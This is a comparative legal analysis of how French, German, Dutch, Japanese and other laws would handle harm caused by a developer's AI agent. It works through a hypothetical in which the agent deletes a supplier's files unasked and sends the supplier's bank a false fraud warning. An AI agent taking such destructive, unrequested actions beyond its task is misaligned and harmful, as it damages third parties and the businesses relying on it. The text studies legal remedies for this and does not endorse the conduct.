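The best-known exception concerned aviation. Coquerel owned land next to that of Clément-Bayard, an airship builder, and along the boundary he put up 16-metre wooden structures topped with metal spikes, which damaged one of the airships. He relied on his right to fence his property. According to the Cour de cassation's *Coquerel v. Clément-Bayard* (1915), the structures were useless for managing his land, too tall to count as a fence, and put up only to harm his neighbour. The court upheld an award of damages and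 an order to remove the spikes. It also agreed that the rest of the structures could stay, because Clément-Bayard had not shown that they had harmed him or were bound to.

Terré and Lequette (2007), in *Propriété. Caractère absolu. Abus de droit*, state the rule narrowly: an installation is abusive if it has no use for its owner and no aim except to harm someone else. The case is often given as a first example of old law being applied to new machines, but it concerned damage to a machine, whereas a Japanese case a few years later concerned damage caused by one.

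Evans and Ramseyer's *Japan v. Shimizu* recounts a dispute over an old pine owned by a banker, Shimizu Rinmo. Local people believed that the sixteenth-century warlord Takeda Shingen had once rested his banner against it. In May 1902 Shimizu asked the state railway either to move a planned line or to compensate him for the damage he expected. An official replied that the track would skirt the tree and not harm it. The line opened in 1904, and locomotives often waited less than two metres from the pine, with its branches hanging over their smokestacks. Shimizu kept writing to the ministry. The tree died in 1914, and he sued in 1917.

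The railway answered that it had burned ordinary coal in ordinary engines. A similar defence had worked in 1916, when Japan's highest court found that a chemical company had not been negligent in polluting the air because it had taken reasonable care. On 3 March 1919 the same court ruled against the railway. The court accepted that railways are indispensable and that people who live beside them must put up with the usual smoke. But it found that this tree had suffered far more than others along the line, and that the railway could have built a wall or laid the track further away. It held that the railway, by letting the tree die, had gone beyond the proper exercise of its right to run trains.

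Nobody had wanted to kill the tree, so this version of abuse does not require malice, which makes the case a much better precedent for S than the airship case. However, the court also found the railway negligent, and the wall is the same kind of precaution as the confirmation step that D left out. Evans and Ramseyer see the judgment as an early example of weighing the cost of precautions against the harm they would prevent. A claimant who can show today that the precaution would have cost less than the harm can probably win under article 709 without arguing abuse.

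Shimizu had demanded ¥3,000. After further appeals, the courts awarded him ¥72.60 and made him pay 90% of costs of about ¥242, which left him roughly ¥145 poorer before he paid his own lawyer. In 1947 the legislature wrote the doctrine into the Japanese code as a ban on abuse of rights.

### From malice to disproportion

*Abuse of rights and social responsibility* arranges the competing tests on a scale, from the sole intent to harm at one end to use contrary to a right's social and economic purpose at the other. The codes have settled at different points on it:

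| Test | Example | Would D's conduct meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | German § 226 forbids using a right if the only possible purpose is to damage someone. | No. D sells the agent to make money. |
| Mainly intent to harm | Moldovan art. 13 forbids using a right predominantly to cause loss. | No, for the same reason. |
| No legitimate interest | The French court stressed that Coquerel's spikes were useless to him. | No. The agent is useful to D and F. |
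| Disproportion | Under Dutch art. 3:13(2), a holder abuses a power if the harm so outweighs the interest in using it that no reasonable holder would have decided to do so. | Perhaps, once D knows of the danger. |
| Deviation from purpose | Dutch art. 3:13(2) also covers using a power for a purpose other than its own. Brazilian art. 187 covers a holder who manifestly exceeds the limits set by the right's economic or social purpose, good faith or good morals. | Perhaps, if D uses secrecy to defeat claims. |

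The Dutch article gives its tests as examples. The third is using a right solely to harm someone, as in Germany. Law & More's *Abuse of enforcement powers*, a law firm's guide, applies the tests to creditors who freeze bank accounts or seize wages.

Tests based on intent rarely succeed because almost anyone can name some interest of their own. Ranieri reports that the strict wording of § 226 left it with hardly any practical importance. After the First World War, German courts instead dealt with abuse of rights under the good-faith clause. Most newer codes also treat abuse as a breach of good faith rather than a tort.

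However, the wider tests let a judge decide what a right is for, which can allow the judge to take away much of it. Ranieri notes that historians have linked the German theory of the 1930s to National Socialist ideology, and that at its worst the theory allowed judges to undermine both statutes and contracts. This danger is a reason to keep the word "manifestly" in the Brazilian article, and the Swiss code uses a similar word.

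### Which right would D be abusing?

The French jurist Marcel Planiol thought the doctrine contradicted itself, since an act cannot be both within a right and wrongful. Most codes do not reflect his objection, but it helps in analysing S's case. Abuse of rights takes away the defence that the defendant was exercising a right. Coquerel could say that he was building on his own land, and the railway that it was entitled to run trains. D has no such defence, because nobody has a right to delete S's files or to tell S's bank that S is a fraud. The doctrine therefore has nothing to remove, leaving the ordinary question of whether D was careless.

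*Abuse of rights and social responsibility* adopts a definition from the Italian scholar Giorgio Pino that leads to the same result. Under this definition, abuse requires that a right can be exercised in several ways and that its holder exercises it in a reprehensible way that places a disproportionate burden on someone else. D did not choose any way of deleting files. It could abuse a right only through its own decisions, such as leaving the agent in service or refusing to release its records.

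Suppose S complains and D keeps selling the agent unchanged. D has now made a choice, which it will defend by claiming a right to sell lawful software. The Japanese ruling fits this quite well, because the court treated running trains as a right and Shimizu had warned the railway for years. A Dutch judge could also weigh D's interests against S's, and D would have a poor reason for doing nothing if it could cheaply restrict the agent to approved addresses.

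Like the duty to monitor products after release, this would help the next supplier more than S, and it adds little to the fault rule.

An injunction is a more promising use of the doctrine. The French courts made Coquerel remove the spikes but let him keep the frames, and a judge could likewise order D to block unrequested messages to banks without taking the agent off the market. However, the French courts also required the harm to be certain. D's agent may well send another false warning to somebody over a million runs, but S can hardly show that its own bank is certain to receive one.

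French judges later developed a related rule that does not require fault. The commentary published with the translated airship judgment describes two decisions of 1971, after which a landowner can be liable for disturbing a neighbour beyond the normal level even if he did nothing wrong. In 1982 the Cour de cassation applied this rule to a builder whose work had made part of an adjacent building collapse. The rule depends on people living or working close together, so it would help S against D only if a court stretched "neighbour" a long way to include companies whose only connection is a retailer's computer.

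Secrecy is a better example of a right that D actually exercises. D may refuse to hand over its test records because they contain trade secrets. The law protects trade secrets mainly against competitors, and S only wants to know why its files disappeared. If D's real aim is to defeat the claim, a Dutch or Brazilian judge could find that it is using secrecy for the wrong purpose. D will answer that competitors also read court files. But a judge could restrict who sees the records, so that risk does not justify withholding all of them.

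Even if S's abuse-of-rights argument fully succeeded, S would get no money. Animus' *Article 13. Abuse of rights*, an online text of the Moldovan provision, sets out the possible consequences unusually clearly: a court may refuse to protect the abused right, order the holder to stop, or award damages for loss that the abuse caused. Refusing to protect D's secrecy would give S the records, but they may not show that D was careless. Damages would not cover the €220,000 that S lost, because the agent caused that loss, not the secrecy.

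Brazil has gone furthest in applying abuse of rights to a statistical model. In November 2014 its Superior Court of Justice (STJ) decided a test case on credit scoring, in which a company uses several variables to calculate the risk of lending to a person. The STJ's *Súmula 550* (2015), a one-sentence summary of this case law, allows scoring without the consumer's consent, but consumers may ask which personal information the company used and where it came from.

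In the 2014 decision, the court treated scoring beyond the legal limits as an abuse under article 187. The score's supplier, the database operator, the data source and the lender that consulted the score can then be liable together and without fault. The court had two situations in mind: the use of excessive or sensitive information, and a wrongful refusal of credit because of incorrect or outdated data.

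Lenders don't normally intend to refuse credit based on outdated data, so abuse covered unintended errors here, and the supplier of the system was liable along with its user. S wants almost exactly this result, but the STJ did not rely on article 187 alone. A 2011 statute on credit data defined the limits and provided for strict and joint liability. S would have to find comparable limits for an agent that handles orders. Without them, a judge would have to decide from scratch when selling such an agent exceeds its economic or social purpose.

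### Duties the contract does not mention

Good faith is easier to apply to carelessness than abuse of rights is, and it covers financial loss as well as property damage. But it applies only between people who already have a relationship.

French and German courts both took an important step in late 1911, sixteen days apart. In the French case, a badly secured barrel injured a passenger's foot on a ship from Tunis to Bône, now in Algeria. His ticket said that only the courts of Marseille could hear claims. He sued in Bône, and the appeal court allowed this because it considered the accident a matter of tort, to which the ticket did not apply. On 21 November the Cour de cassation disagreed. It held that a contract of carriage includes a duty to bring the passenger to his destination safe and sound, so his claim was contractual and the Marseille clause applied.

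The judges created the safety obligation in a case that the injured man lost. It helped later passengers, who no longer had to prove that the carrier was careless. French courts extended the obligation to many other contracts, usually relying more on the code's reference to equity than on good faith.

On 7 December the German Reichsgericht decided the case of a woman who had asked to see linoleum in a department store. An employee moved some rolls aside, and they fell on her and her child. Although she had not bought anything yet, the court found a relationship similar to a contract, so the store was liable for its employee's carelessness and could not escape liability by proving that it had selected him well.

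The German code now contains these duties expressly. Under section 241(2), added in 2002, an obligation may require each party to take account of the other's "rights, legal interests and other interests", in the translation published by the Federal Ministry of Justice. Section 311(2) applies the same duty to people still negotiating. Section 242 itself requires only that a debtor perform in good faith, with regard to customary practice.

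### What D owes F

D knew about the three deletions when it sold the agent, and F did not. Under article 1112-1 of the French code, in force since 2016, a party must disclose information it knows to be decisive for the other's consent if the other is legitimately unaware of it. The parties cannot exclude this duty. A German court could reach a similar result under §§ 241(2) and 311(2). If D had told F, F might have kept backups, limited what the agent could delete, or bought something else.

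French courts go further with computer suppliers and require them to advise their customers. The supplier must find out what the customer needs and warn of the product's limits, and it owes more to a small retailer than to a company with its own engineers. The courts have also held that a supplier of complex products such as computers has not fully delivered them until it gets them working properly. F could rely on this delivery rule if the agent never handled orders reliably, but less easily if it worked for months and then deleted files once.

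Customers are also expected to protect themselves. In 2003 the higher regional court in Hamm dismissed a company's claim for data it had lost while a computer firm was working on its system, because the company had neglected its backups. D would certainly cite this decision against F. F's best answer is that people back up their data against the failures they expect, and D had kept quiet about this one.

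Whether D must provide updates is less settled. The German code, following an EU directive, requires businesses to provide updates for digital products they sell to consumers, but F is not a consumer. F would have to rely on the contract itself or argue that good faith obliges D to correct a dangerous fault that only D can correct. The good-faith argument seems fairly persuasive while F is paying for a continuing service and D can send the correction to all its customers at once. It is weaker if F bought a program outright years ago and D has since replaced it.

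The Hangzhou court refused to treat a chatbot's promise as a promise by its provider. If judges follow that ruling, F cannot make these duties stricter by pointing to reassuring messages from the agent.

Suing in contract also shifts part of the burden of proof. Under § 280(1), once F proves that D breached a duty, D has to show that it was not responsible for the breach. For the deletions, F can point to D's silence, which D will struggle to explain. For the fraud warning, F first has to identify something D should have told it. D could not have disclosed a behaviour it had never seen, but it could have said that the agent sometimes took consequential steps unasked, and F might then have required approval for outgoing messages. Good faith therefore gives F a little help even with the unpredicted harm, because the duty to inform concerns what D knew about the agent in general.

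### Caps and exclusions

D has probably limited its liability. Suppose its standard terms cap all claims at €15,000. If F has to pay S €20,000 for the lost files, the cap leaves F to pay €5,000 itself, even if D is plainly at fault.

German law controls such terms through good faith. Nobody can exclude liability for intent in advance (§ 276(3)). Section 307 goes much further for standard terms, which a company drafts for more than two contracts and does not negotiate in detail. It invalidates any such term that unreasonably disadvantages the other side contrary to good faith. Section 309 prohibits specific terms, including those that limit liability for gross negligence or for careless injury to a person.

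The list does not apply directly to contracts between businesses, but § 310(1) lets judges strike out the same terms under § 307, provided the judges take commercial practice into account. The Bundesgerichtshof has treated the ban on limiting liability for gross negligence as a strong indication that such terms are invalid between businesses too. A term is also suspect if it restricts a contract's basic duties so much that the contract loses its purpose. So D can hardly sell an agent for handling orders while disclaiming all responsibility for what happens to them.

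French courts have been more willing to accept a cap that both sides negotiated. Oracle had promised the car-parts maker Faurecia a new version of its software and never delivered it. In 2010 the Cour de cassation upheld the cap in their contract, ruling that a cap is void only if it contradicts the substance of the supplier's main obligation. Faurecia had obtained a 49% discount, and the parties had agreed in the contract that the prices reflected how they had divided the risk. F probably clicked to accept D's terms without changing them, so it has a better argument against the cap than Faurecia had.

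The German controls may change. Noerr's *Update Commercial 2026* (2026), a law firm's overview, mentions proposals launched in 2025 to revise the law on standard terms between businesses. The German printing and media association opposes any weakening. Its entry in the parliament's lobby register, *Keine Abminderung bestehender AGB-rechtlicher Standards* (Bundesverband Druck und Medien, 2024), stresses the position of small and medium-sized companies, which seldom have the bargaining power to change a large supplier's terms. Small deployers of AI are in the same position.

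A term that sends disputes to a distant court, like the one on the ship's ticket, is already harder to attack with national fairness rules. According to Noerr's *Commercial Update 2026* (2026), the EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that national standards do not determine whether a one-sided clause of this kind is too unclear or unbalanced.

### S as an outsider to the contract

S is not bound by D's terms or protected by D's contractual duties. The usual justification is that contracting parties choose each other and can price the risk. If D owed the same care to everyone F deals with, it would face an unknown number of potential claimants who have paid it nothing.

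German courts allow a narrow exception, called a contract with protective effect for third parties. In 1976 the Bundesgerichtshof applied it to a girl who had slipped on a vegetable leaf in a supermarket while her mother was shopping. The store's duty to the mother extended to the child. The exception can also cover purely financial loss. In 1965 the court let a daughter claim against a lawyer who had put off preparing her father's will until it was too late. She had lost part of the inheritance her father meant to leave her.

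S would have to meet four conditions. S must be exposed to D's performance much as F is, F must have a legitimate interest in protecting S, D must have been able to recognise both facts, and S must need the protection. The agent worked directly on files that S shared with F, F has good reason to want its suppliers' files kept safe, and D had to expect F to have suppliers. So S has a respectable case on every condition except need.

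In 1978 the Bundesgerichtshof refused to extend a lease's protection to a subtenant because the subtenant had an equivalent contractual claim against the main tenant. S likewise has a contract with F. If F was careless, for instance because it gave the agent far more access than necessary, S can sue F, and F can try to recover the money from D, up to any liability cap that is still valid. If F did nothing wrong, S may have no such claim and would then need the protection. That is probably the case in which S should try this argument.

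The fowl pest decision, which did not let the farmer rely on the vet's contract, is still a serious obstacle because a software supply chain looks rather similar. S could argue that D's agent was more than a product that F passed on, since it was handling S's own files when it deleted them. If a court accepted this, S could claim its lost sales despite the limits of § 823(1), and D would have to disprove its responsibility for any breach. But D would still owe nothing for a warning that it could not have prevented with reasonable care.

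French law offers S a more direct route. Since 2006 the Cour de cassation has allowed people outside a contract to rely on its breach when they sue in tort, without proving a separate fault. It confirmed this in 2020 in a case from Réunion, where a fire had stopped a power plant from supplying a sugar factory. Another sugar company lost money because it had to process some of the factory's cane. That company's insurer could rely on the plant's breach of contract, even though neither the company nor the insurer was a party to the contract.

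S's claim then depends on what D promised F. If D guaranteed that the agent would write only to approved addresses, the message to the bank broke that promise, whether or not D could have predicted it. S could rely on the breach to claim for the sales it lost through the warning. If D promised only to take reasonable care, S still has to prove carelessness.

However, in July 2024 the commercial chamber of the Cour de cassation held that an outsider who relies on a contract in this way is also subject to its limits on liability. The passenger from Tunis faced much the same problem in 1911. If D's cap of €15,000 is valid against F, it also applies to S, even though S never saw it.

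## What the victim must prove and which losses count

Most of the evidence is on D's computers, whichever clause S relies on. Even if a court agrees that D should have made its agent ask before deleting anything, S gets nothing unless it can show that asking would have saved its files and that the law protects what it lost.

### How sure a judge has to be

In most civil-law countries, the victim must convince the judge to near certainty, or at least to a high degree of probability, according to *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. In common-law countries, any probability above 50% is enough. Germany and France traditionally apply a strict standard. Japan's Supreme Court required a high degree of probability in a 1975 case about a child who fell ill after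 a lumbar puncture, but added that an ordinary person must have no doubt left, so in practice its standard differs little from the strict one.

The strict standard doesn't apply to the size of the loss. Once a German claimant has proved that the defendant caused an injury, the judge may estimate how much money it cost. S therefore needs less evidence to show how much it lost than to show what caused the loss.

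S could attack three of D's decisions:

- *Training.* S would have to show that D used data or a method that a careful developer would have avoided, and that the alternative would have produced a model that left S's files alone. Hardly anyone can prove the second part about a single deletion.
- *Testing.* S would have to show that D tested too little, that better tests would have revealed more, and that D would then have changed the agent.
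- *Release.* S would have to show that D knew about the deletions and sold the agent without a safeguard that would have stopped this one.

The release decision is the best one to challenge because S then does not have to explain the model's behaviour. A confirmation step would have stopped the deletion whatever caused it, unless F's staff would have clicked "yes" without reading.

In each case the court asks whether the harm would still have happened if D had acted properly. This is hard to answer for AI, because even a careful developer's model makes mistakes. D can admit that it was careless and still argue that a carefully built agent might have deleted the same files.

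Experts are also expensive. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies gives the example of a smoke detector that fails to sound. Anyone can see bad wiring, but if the firmware is faulty, somebody has to analyse the code and how well it suits the hardware. A model that has learned from data is harder still to analyse, and an update may have introduced the fault after the sale. The loser may eventually have to pay for the expert, but S must decide whether to sue before it knows who will lose. An analysis of D's model could easily cost more than the €20,000 that S spent on its files.

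### What judges can do about missing proof

Judges can make proof easier without a new statute by inferring a cause from its typical effects, so that the victim need not prove every link in the causal chain. The burden of proof stays with the victim, and the defendant can defeat the inference by showing a genuine possibility that events happened differently.

This should help S with the deletions. If a developer leaves out a confirmation step and its agent then deletes files without asking, a judge can reasonably infer that the omission contributed to the deletion. It helps much less with the false fraud warning, because such inferences rest on experience, and nobody has enough experience of agents writing to banks to say what typically causes them to do so.

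Reversing the burden of proof helps the victim more. German courts did this for manufacturers in the fowl pest case, but only for fault and only after the victim has proved a defect. The law in Bulgaria, Estonia, Hungary and Slovakia goes further and presumes fault in general, so D would have to disprove fault from the start. The Czech code presumes negligence once the defendant has breached a legal duty.

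Reversals of the burden of proving *causation* are rarer. German law has one for gross medical errors, and in 2017 the Bundesgerichtshof extended it to lifeguards and to a home emergency-call service. Both had a duty to protect life and health. A patient harmed by a diagnostic system whose developer was grossly careless could try to argue by analogy, but S could not, because it lost files and sales.

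Courts can also order a party to produce documents. Under article 145 of the French code of civil procedure, a judge can do so before any lawsuit begins if the claimant has a legitimate reason to preserve or establish evidence. S should apply early, because D may replace its model within months. German judges can order a party to produce a document that either side has referred to, but S can't use this to search D's records in the hope of finding something. The Chinese duty to hand over training records, which applies in copyright cases, is more favourable to claimants.

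If the records are missing, judges may hold that against whoever should have kept them. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies reports that courts have done this in medical cases and may do the same with log files. It wanted legislatures to make this a rule, so that when a log is missing, courts would presume the fact it would have shown. The proposed rule is not law, and neither are the presumptions in the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, but a judge who is free to weigh the evidence can often reach the same result.

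None of this is much use if D's logs are complete but still don't explain what the agent did.

### If better testing would have cut the risk by 40%

Suppose S proves that D tested carelessly. Experts agree that proper testing would have led D to fix part of the problem, cutting unrequested deletions by 40%, from 3 to 1.8 in 10,000 runs. In a million runs, the agent deletes files about 300 times. With proper testing, the figure would have been about 180, so D's carelessness caused about 120 deletions. But nobody can tell whether S's files were among the 120 or the 180.

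Under an all-or-nothing rule, S and every other victim recover nothing, since a 40% probability falls short of every standard of proof. Under a proportional rule, each victim recovers 40% of their loss. The average loss in the table is again assumed to be €2,000.

| | All-or-nothing | Proportional |
|---|---|---|
| S recovers, out of €20,000 | €0 | €8,000 |
| D pays to all 300 victims | €0 | €240,000 |
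| Loss that D's carelessness caused | €240,000 | €240,000 |

The all-or-nothing rule can also make the developer pay too much. If proper testing would have prevented 60% of the deletions, a court that requires only a 51% probability would make D pay all 300 victims €600,000, although its carelessness caused €360,000 of the loss. A court that requires near certainty would still award nothing. Such errors may partly cancel out across unrelated accidents, because the probabilities differ from case to case. They add up when mass-market software causes the harm, because the same percentage applies to every victim.

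French courts reach a proportional result through the doctrine of *lost chance*, which they developed for clients whose lawyers missed a deadline and patients whose doctors failed to warn them of a risk. The claimant's loss is the chance itself, so damages are only a fraction of what was at stake. Formally, this does not change the standard of proof. S would still have to prove with near certainty that D's fault deprived it of a 40% chance of keeping its files.

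The new Belgian code provides for this more directly. Under article 6.22, if it is uncertain whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's fault, the victim receives partial compensation in proportion to the likelihood that the fault caused it. The likelihood need not reach any minimum, but it must be more than hypothetical. In 2006 the Dutch Supreme Court made an employer pay 55% of the damage to a worker with lung cancer who had both inhaled asbestos and smoked. It has since told lower courts to use proportional compensation with restraint. German courts generally reject claims for a lost chance in tort because § 823(1) protects health and property, not chances. Japan's Supreme Court has accepted a lost possibility of survival as a protected interest in medical cases, but these offer little guidance on a supplier's liability.

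Proportional liability also has faults. The 120 businesses that D harmed receive only 40% of their loss, while the other 180 receive money for losses that D did not cause. A court would also have to estimate the 40% figure without test results, because D never ran the tests.

On this last point, software may be easier than medicine. A doctor cannot treat the same patient again, but an expert can run the task that F gave the agent a thousand times on the old version and then on a corrected one. If the old version often deletes the files and the corrected one never does, S can prove far more than a 40% chance. This works only if D kept the old version and F kept the logs. For the fraud warning, re-running the task would be S's only realistic way to find a percentage, because D's tests never produced one.

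### Developer, fine-tuner, deployer and user

D may not be the only candidate. Suppose another company, T, had fine-tuned D's model (trained it further) on retail orders before F bought it. F then gave the agent permission to delete files, and an employee of F typed an ambiguous instruction.

Often all of these contribute. D's model tended to tidy up folders, T's training strengthened that tendency, and F's permission made the deletion possible. If each was careless, and avoiding any one of these mistakes would have saved the files, each is normally liable to S for the full €20,000, and they divide the cost among themselves afterwards.

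The case is harder if only one of D, T and F caused the deletion and nobody knows which. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies found that European legal systems traditionally hold either nobody liable or, in the majority view, everyone liable for the whole loss. The German, Dutch and Japanese codes all have provisions of the second kind. Belgium's article 6.23 instead divides liability by probability. If a judge puts the odds at 50% for D, 30% for T and 20% for F, S can collect €10,000 from D, €6,000 from T and €4,000 from F. If T is bankrupt, S loses €6,000. Under the majority rule, S could collect everything from D, and D would bear the loss from T's bankruptcy.

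Both rules assume that each company acted wrongfully. If D was careless and T was not, the rival explanation involves no wrongdoing, and a German court would again ask whether S has proved its case against D. The more companies take reasonable care, the more often S will be in this position.

The expert group suggested treating companies that supply parts of one "commercial and technological unit" as jointly liable. The victim would have to show only that some part of the unit caused the harm in a way that gives rise to liability. Joint marketing, technical interdependence and how exclusively the parts are combined with each other would help determine whether they form a unit. D and T would probably fall under this rule if they sold the agent as a package, but F probably wouldn't, because it only bought the agent.

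Koch and colleagues prefer a single defendant for product claims. If a smartwatch needs another company's app to work and a flaw in the app causes injury, the victim should be able to sue the maker of the watch, who can then recover from the app's developer. Bertolini's single responsible operator serves the same purpose. Either would spare S an argument about how three companies' software works. But judges applying a fault clause can't choose a defendant for convenience, because they must find that defendant at fault.

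### Which losses the codes protect

Every code protects people against bodily injury and damage to their physical property. If D's software had steered a robot into one of S's employees and broken the employee's leg, the injury would clearly count.

It is less certain whether lost *data* count. The German code limits things to physical objects, but the Austrian code does not. Product liability law traditionally compensated lost data only as a consequence of physical damage, for example to a hard disk (Ebers, Gsell and colleagues, 2025, *Neue europäische Produkthaftung*). German lawyers can extend this a little by arguing that deleting a file changes the disk and so damages it, but that works only if the disk belongs to S. If S's files were on F's server or in a cloud company's data centre, S owned nothing that the agent damaged. Whether S recovers its €20,000 may therefore depend on where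 F stored the files.

The new Product Liability Directive protects data in their own right, but it excludes data used for professional purposes, such as S's order files. Ebers and colleagues point out that the directive does not specify whether it covers deleted data that represent money, such as digital assets, or a customer database that gradually fills up with bad data.

*Reputation* is protected everywhere in some form. But French courts may treat a false accusation as defamation under the press law of 1881, which applies instead of article 1240 and gives victims only three months to sue. S could therefore lose the right to sue by waiting for D to finish its internal investigation.

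France compensates *mental harm* such as distress quite freely, while Germany normally requires a recognised illness or a serious violation of personality rights. Product liability does not cover purely emotional harm, as Koch and colleagues note. Under data protection law, by contrast, the EU Court of Justice accepted in 2023 that fear of someone misusing leaked personal data can itself count as damage. A chatbot user who becomes ill has a plausible claim in either country if they can prove the cause, but one who was merely upset has a better chance in France.

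*Discrimination* mostly falls under special statutes, which usually apply to the employer or landlord rather than the company that built the selection software. A rejected applicant could try suing the developer under the general clause, and in France could claim for the lost chance of getting the job. Proof is again the main obstacle, because an applicant who doesn't know who was hired can hardly show that a model was biased. In 2012 the EU Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired somebody else, though a court may take into account the employer's refusal to disclose anything.

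Some harm is spread thinly over many people. If an agent overcharges 200,000 customers by €3 each, they lose €600,000 together, but none will sue. Ebers and colleagues suggest that AI may make such harm easier to trace, since a system's records can connect thousands of small losses to one source. The remaining obstacle is the cost of suing, which general clauses on fault do not reduce. Victims need a procedure for collective claims, such as the one Dutch law has offered since 2020.

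The codes differ most on *pure financial loss*, which is loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. German courts drew the line in two cases about power cuts. In 1958, a factory that had only lost production received nothing from the company that had damaged the cable. In 1964, the owner of an incubator received compensation because the power cut had damaged the owner's property by spoiling the eggs inside.

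The table assumes that the claimant has already proved fault and causation.

| Loss | France | Germany | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury, physical property | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deleted data | Yes | If the deletion damaged the claimant's own device or another protected right | Yes | Yes, if the court finds a legally protected interest |
| Reputation | Yes, but often under press law | Yes, as part of the right of personality; § 824 for threats to credit | Yes | Yes |
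| Distress alone | Yes | Mainly illness or serious violations of personality | Mainly illness or serious violations of personality | Yes |
| Pure financial loss | Yes, if certain and direct | Mainly under §§ 823(2), 824 and 826 | Yes, if the broken rule protects against it | Often, depending on how serious the wrong was |
| S's €20,000 for files | Likely | Depends on where the files were | Likely | Likely |
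| S's €200,000 in sales | Likely, as far as S lost profit | Only what follows from damage to a protected right, or falls under § 824 | Possible | Possible |

The €200,000 is an upper limit, because courts compare S's financial position with what it would have been without the wrong, and a company that makes fewer sales also buys fewer goods. If S saved €140,000 on stock and delivery, it lost €60,000.

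S must also say which sales it lost for which reason. Some customers may have left because S could not fulfil orders without its files, and others because S's bank froze its credit after the warning. In Germany, the reason determines which provision could cover the loss. If the deletion damaged S's property, § 823(1) covers the profit lost through the missing files as a consequence of that damage. The profit lost through the warning needs a different basis, most obviously § 824.

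### Two ways around the German list

Many German buyers of diesel cars had a similar problem with § 823(1). Their cars ran normally and had hurt nobody, but contained illegal devices that reduced exhaust cleaning in ordinary driving, so the buyers had paid for cars that the authorities might take off the road. Their loss was purely financial, and most had no contract with the manufacturer.

The first way around the list was § 826, on intentional harm against good morals. In May 2020 the Bundesgerichtshof held Volkswagen liable under it. The company had deceived the licensing authority with software that detected official tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. Buyers could return the car for a refund, minus the value of the use they had made of it.

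Other manufacturers had used "thermal windows", which reduce exhaust cleaning outside a certain temperature range. IWW Institut's *BGH bejaht erstmalig Schadensersatz bei Diesel-Fahrzeugen mit Thermofenster*, a briefing on the later case law, explains that buyers of these cars mostly lost their claims because they couldn't prove immoral intent.

German courts also treat harm as intentional if the defendant foresaw it as possible and accepted it, even without such a scheme. A developer that found frequent deletions in testing, hid the results from customers and kept selling might therefore fall under § 826. D's silence about 3 deletions in 10,000 runs is very different from the conduct in the Volkswagen case, and D could not have accepted a fraud warning that it never foresaw.

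The second way was § 823(2), which covers breach of a statute that protects others. For years the Bundesgerichtshof refused to apply it to the diesel cars because it thought the EU's emission rules did not protect a buyer's interest in avoiding an unwanted contract. Then, on 21 March 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in a Mercedes case that the rules on approving car models also protect individual buyers. Each car comes with a certificate in which the manufacturer states that the car complies with the law, and the court saw this as a direct link between manufacturer and buyer.

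The Bundesgerichtshof (2023) changed its position three months later. The claimant had bought a used diesel car in November 2017 and had lost in two courts. The judges sent the case back and told the lower court how to decide it.

A careless breach is now enough. The buyer can't return the car on this basis, but can claim the difference between the price and what the car was worth, given the risk that the authorities might restrict its use. The judge must set this at between 5% and 15% of the price, or €1,000 to €3,000 for a €20,000 car. Less than 5% would fall short of the effective sanction that EU law requires, and more than 15% would be disproportionate for mere carelessness. The judge doesn't need an expert, and neither side may argue that the true loss was outside the range.

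This shortcut is remarkable because German courts usually insist on the actual loss. A Bavarian appeal court refused to follow it in 2023, arguing that it contradicted the main purpose of the rules, but the Bundesgerichtshof (2025) was still applying it in December 2025. A similar range would be convenient in AI cases, since a company that buys an agent with a hidden defect also overpays by an amount nobody can measure. It would suit F better than S, whose loss is unrelated to the agent's price.

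The judgment also requires a manufacturer that has broken a sufficiently specific rule to prove that it was not careless, and it can't do so by showing that the whole industry did the same. The court in Hangzhou, by contrast, judged a chatbot provider partly against the market average. Under the first judgment, a car manufacturer can still escape liability if the authority approved the exact device, or would have approved it if asked, and the manufacturer therefore made an unavoidable mistake about the law.

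### Could the AI Act protect S?

If a duty in the EU's AI Act counts as a protective statute in Germany, § 823(2) would cover S's financial loss regardless of who owned the disk. The Bundesgerichtshof requires that protecting individuals be at least one of the rule's aims, not just a side effect of compliance. The claimant must also belong to the protected group, the loss must be of the kind the rule was meant to prevent, and a claim for damages must fit into the liability system as a whole.

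The most detailed case for treating parts of the AI Act as protective statutes concerns copyright. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright* examines two duties that article 53 places on companies that provide general-purpose models. They must have a policy for respecting copyright, including authors' objections to the use of their work for data mining, and must publish a summary of their training content. The post argues that both duties qualify because copyright belongs to individuals, the Act's preamble says the summary should help copyright holders enforce their rights, and the authorities can't check every violation themselves.

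EU case law supports that last point. In 2002 the EU Court of Justice allowed a fruit trader to sue a competitor over breaches of EU quality standards, because private lawsuits make such rules more effective. According to the article, however, the court has never given clear criteria, and the "direct link" from the Mercedes case remains vague.

The argument is fairly strong for copyright holders, because the preamble mentions them. S can't cite a similar passage, and the Act's main duties on risk probably don't apply to D's agent. Even if they did, S would have to argue that the fundamental rights those duties protect include property and the freedom to run a business. But if that argument were enough, the Act would protect against almost any financial loss, and the German list would lose most of its purpose.

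The comparison with the diesel cases also favours F over S. Providers of high-risk systems must draw up a declaration that the system complies with the Act, much as car makers certify their cars. A business that buys the system may rely on that declaration, whereas a supplier that has never heard of the agent does not rely on it.

S would also have difficulty proving fault. Fault was presumed against the car makers because the ban on such devices was specific enough. The Bundesgerichtshof has refused to presume fault where a statute forbids a result without describing the required conduct. A duty to keep logs is specific, but failing to keep them does not cause files to be deleted. The duty to manage risks is more closely related to what happened to S, but it is probably too open-ended to support the presumption.

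Another possible basis for S's claim is the German criminal law against unlawfully deleting someone else's data. The expert group thought that breaking such a rule should lead to liability. But the offence requires intent, and a claim for damages based on a protective statute requires the same mental element as the statute itself. S could therefore rely on it against a hacker but not against D.

### Losses larger than the developer

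A judgment is worth no more than the defendant can pay. Suppose an update makes D's agent send false warnings about 5,000 suppliers, and each loses €200,000, for a total of €1 billion. If D has €50 million and no insurance, each supplier receives at most €10,000, or 5% of its loss, even if D admits full liability.

Liability also gives D less reason to be careful. Creditors of a limited company normally can't claim against its shareholders, so once a loss exceeds €50 million, D's owners lose nothing more, even if it reaches €1 billion. This problem arises under strict liability as well as fault-based liability.

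Suppliers can look for other defendants, since F and D's other customers may have been careless too. Joint liability helps here by letting a victim collect from whichever company is still solvent. But retailers that took reasonable care owe nothing under a fault rule, and many of them are smaller than D.

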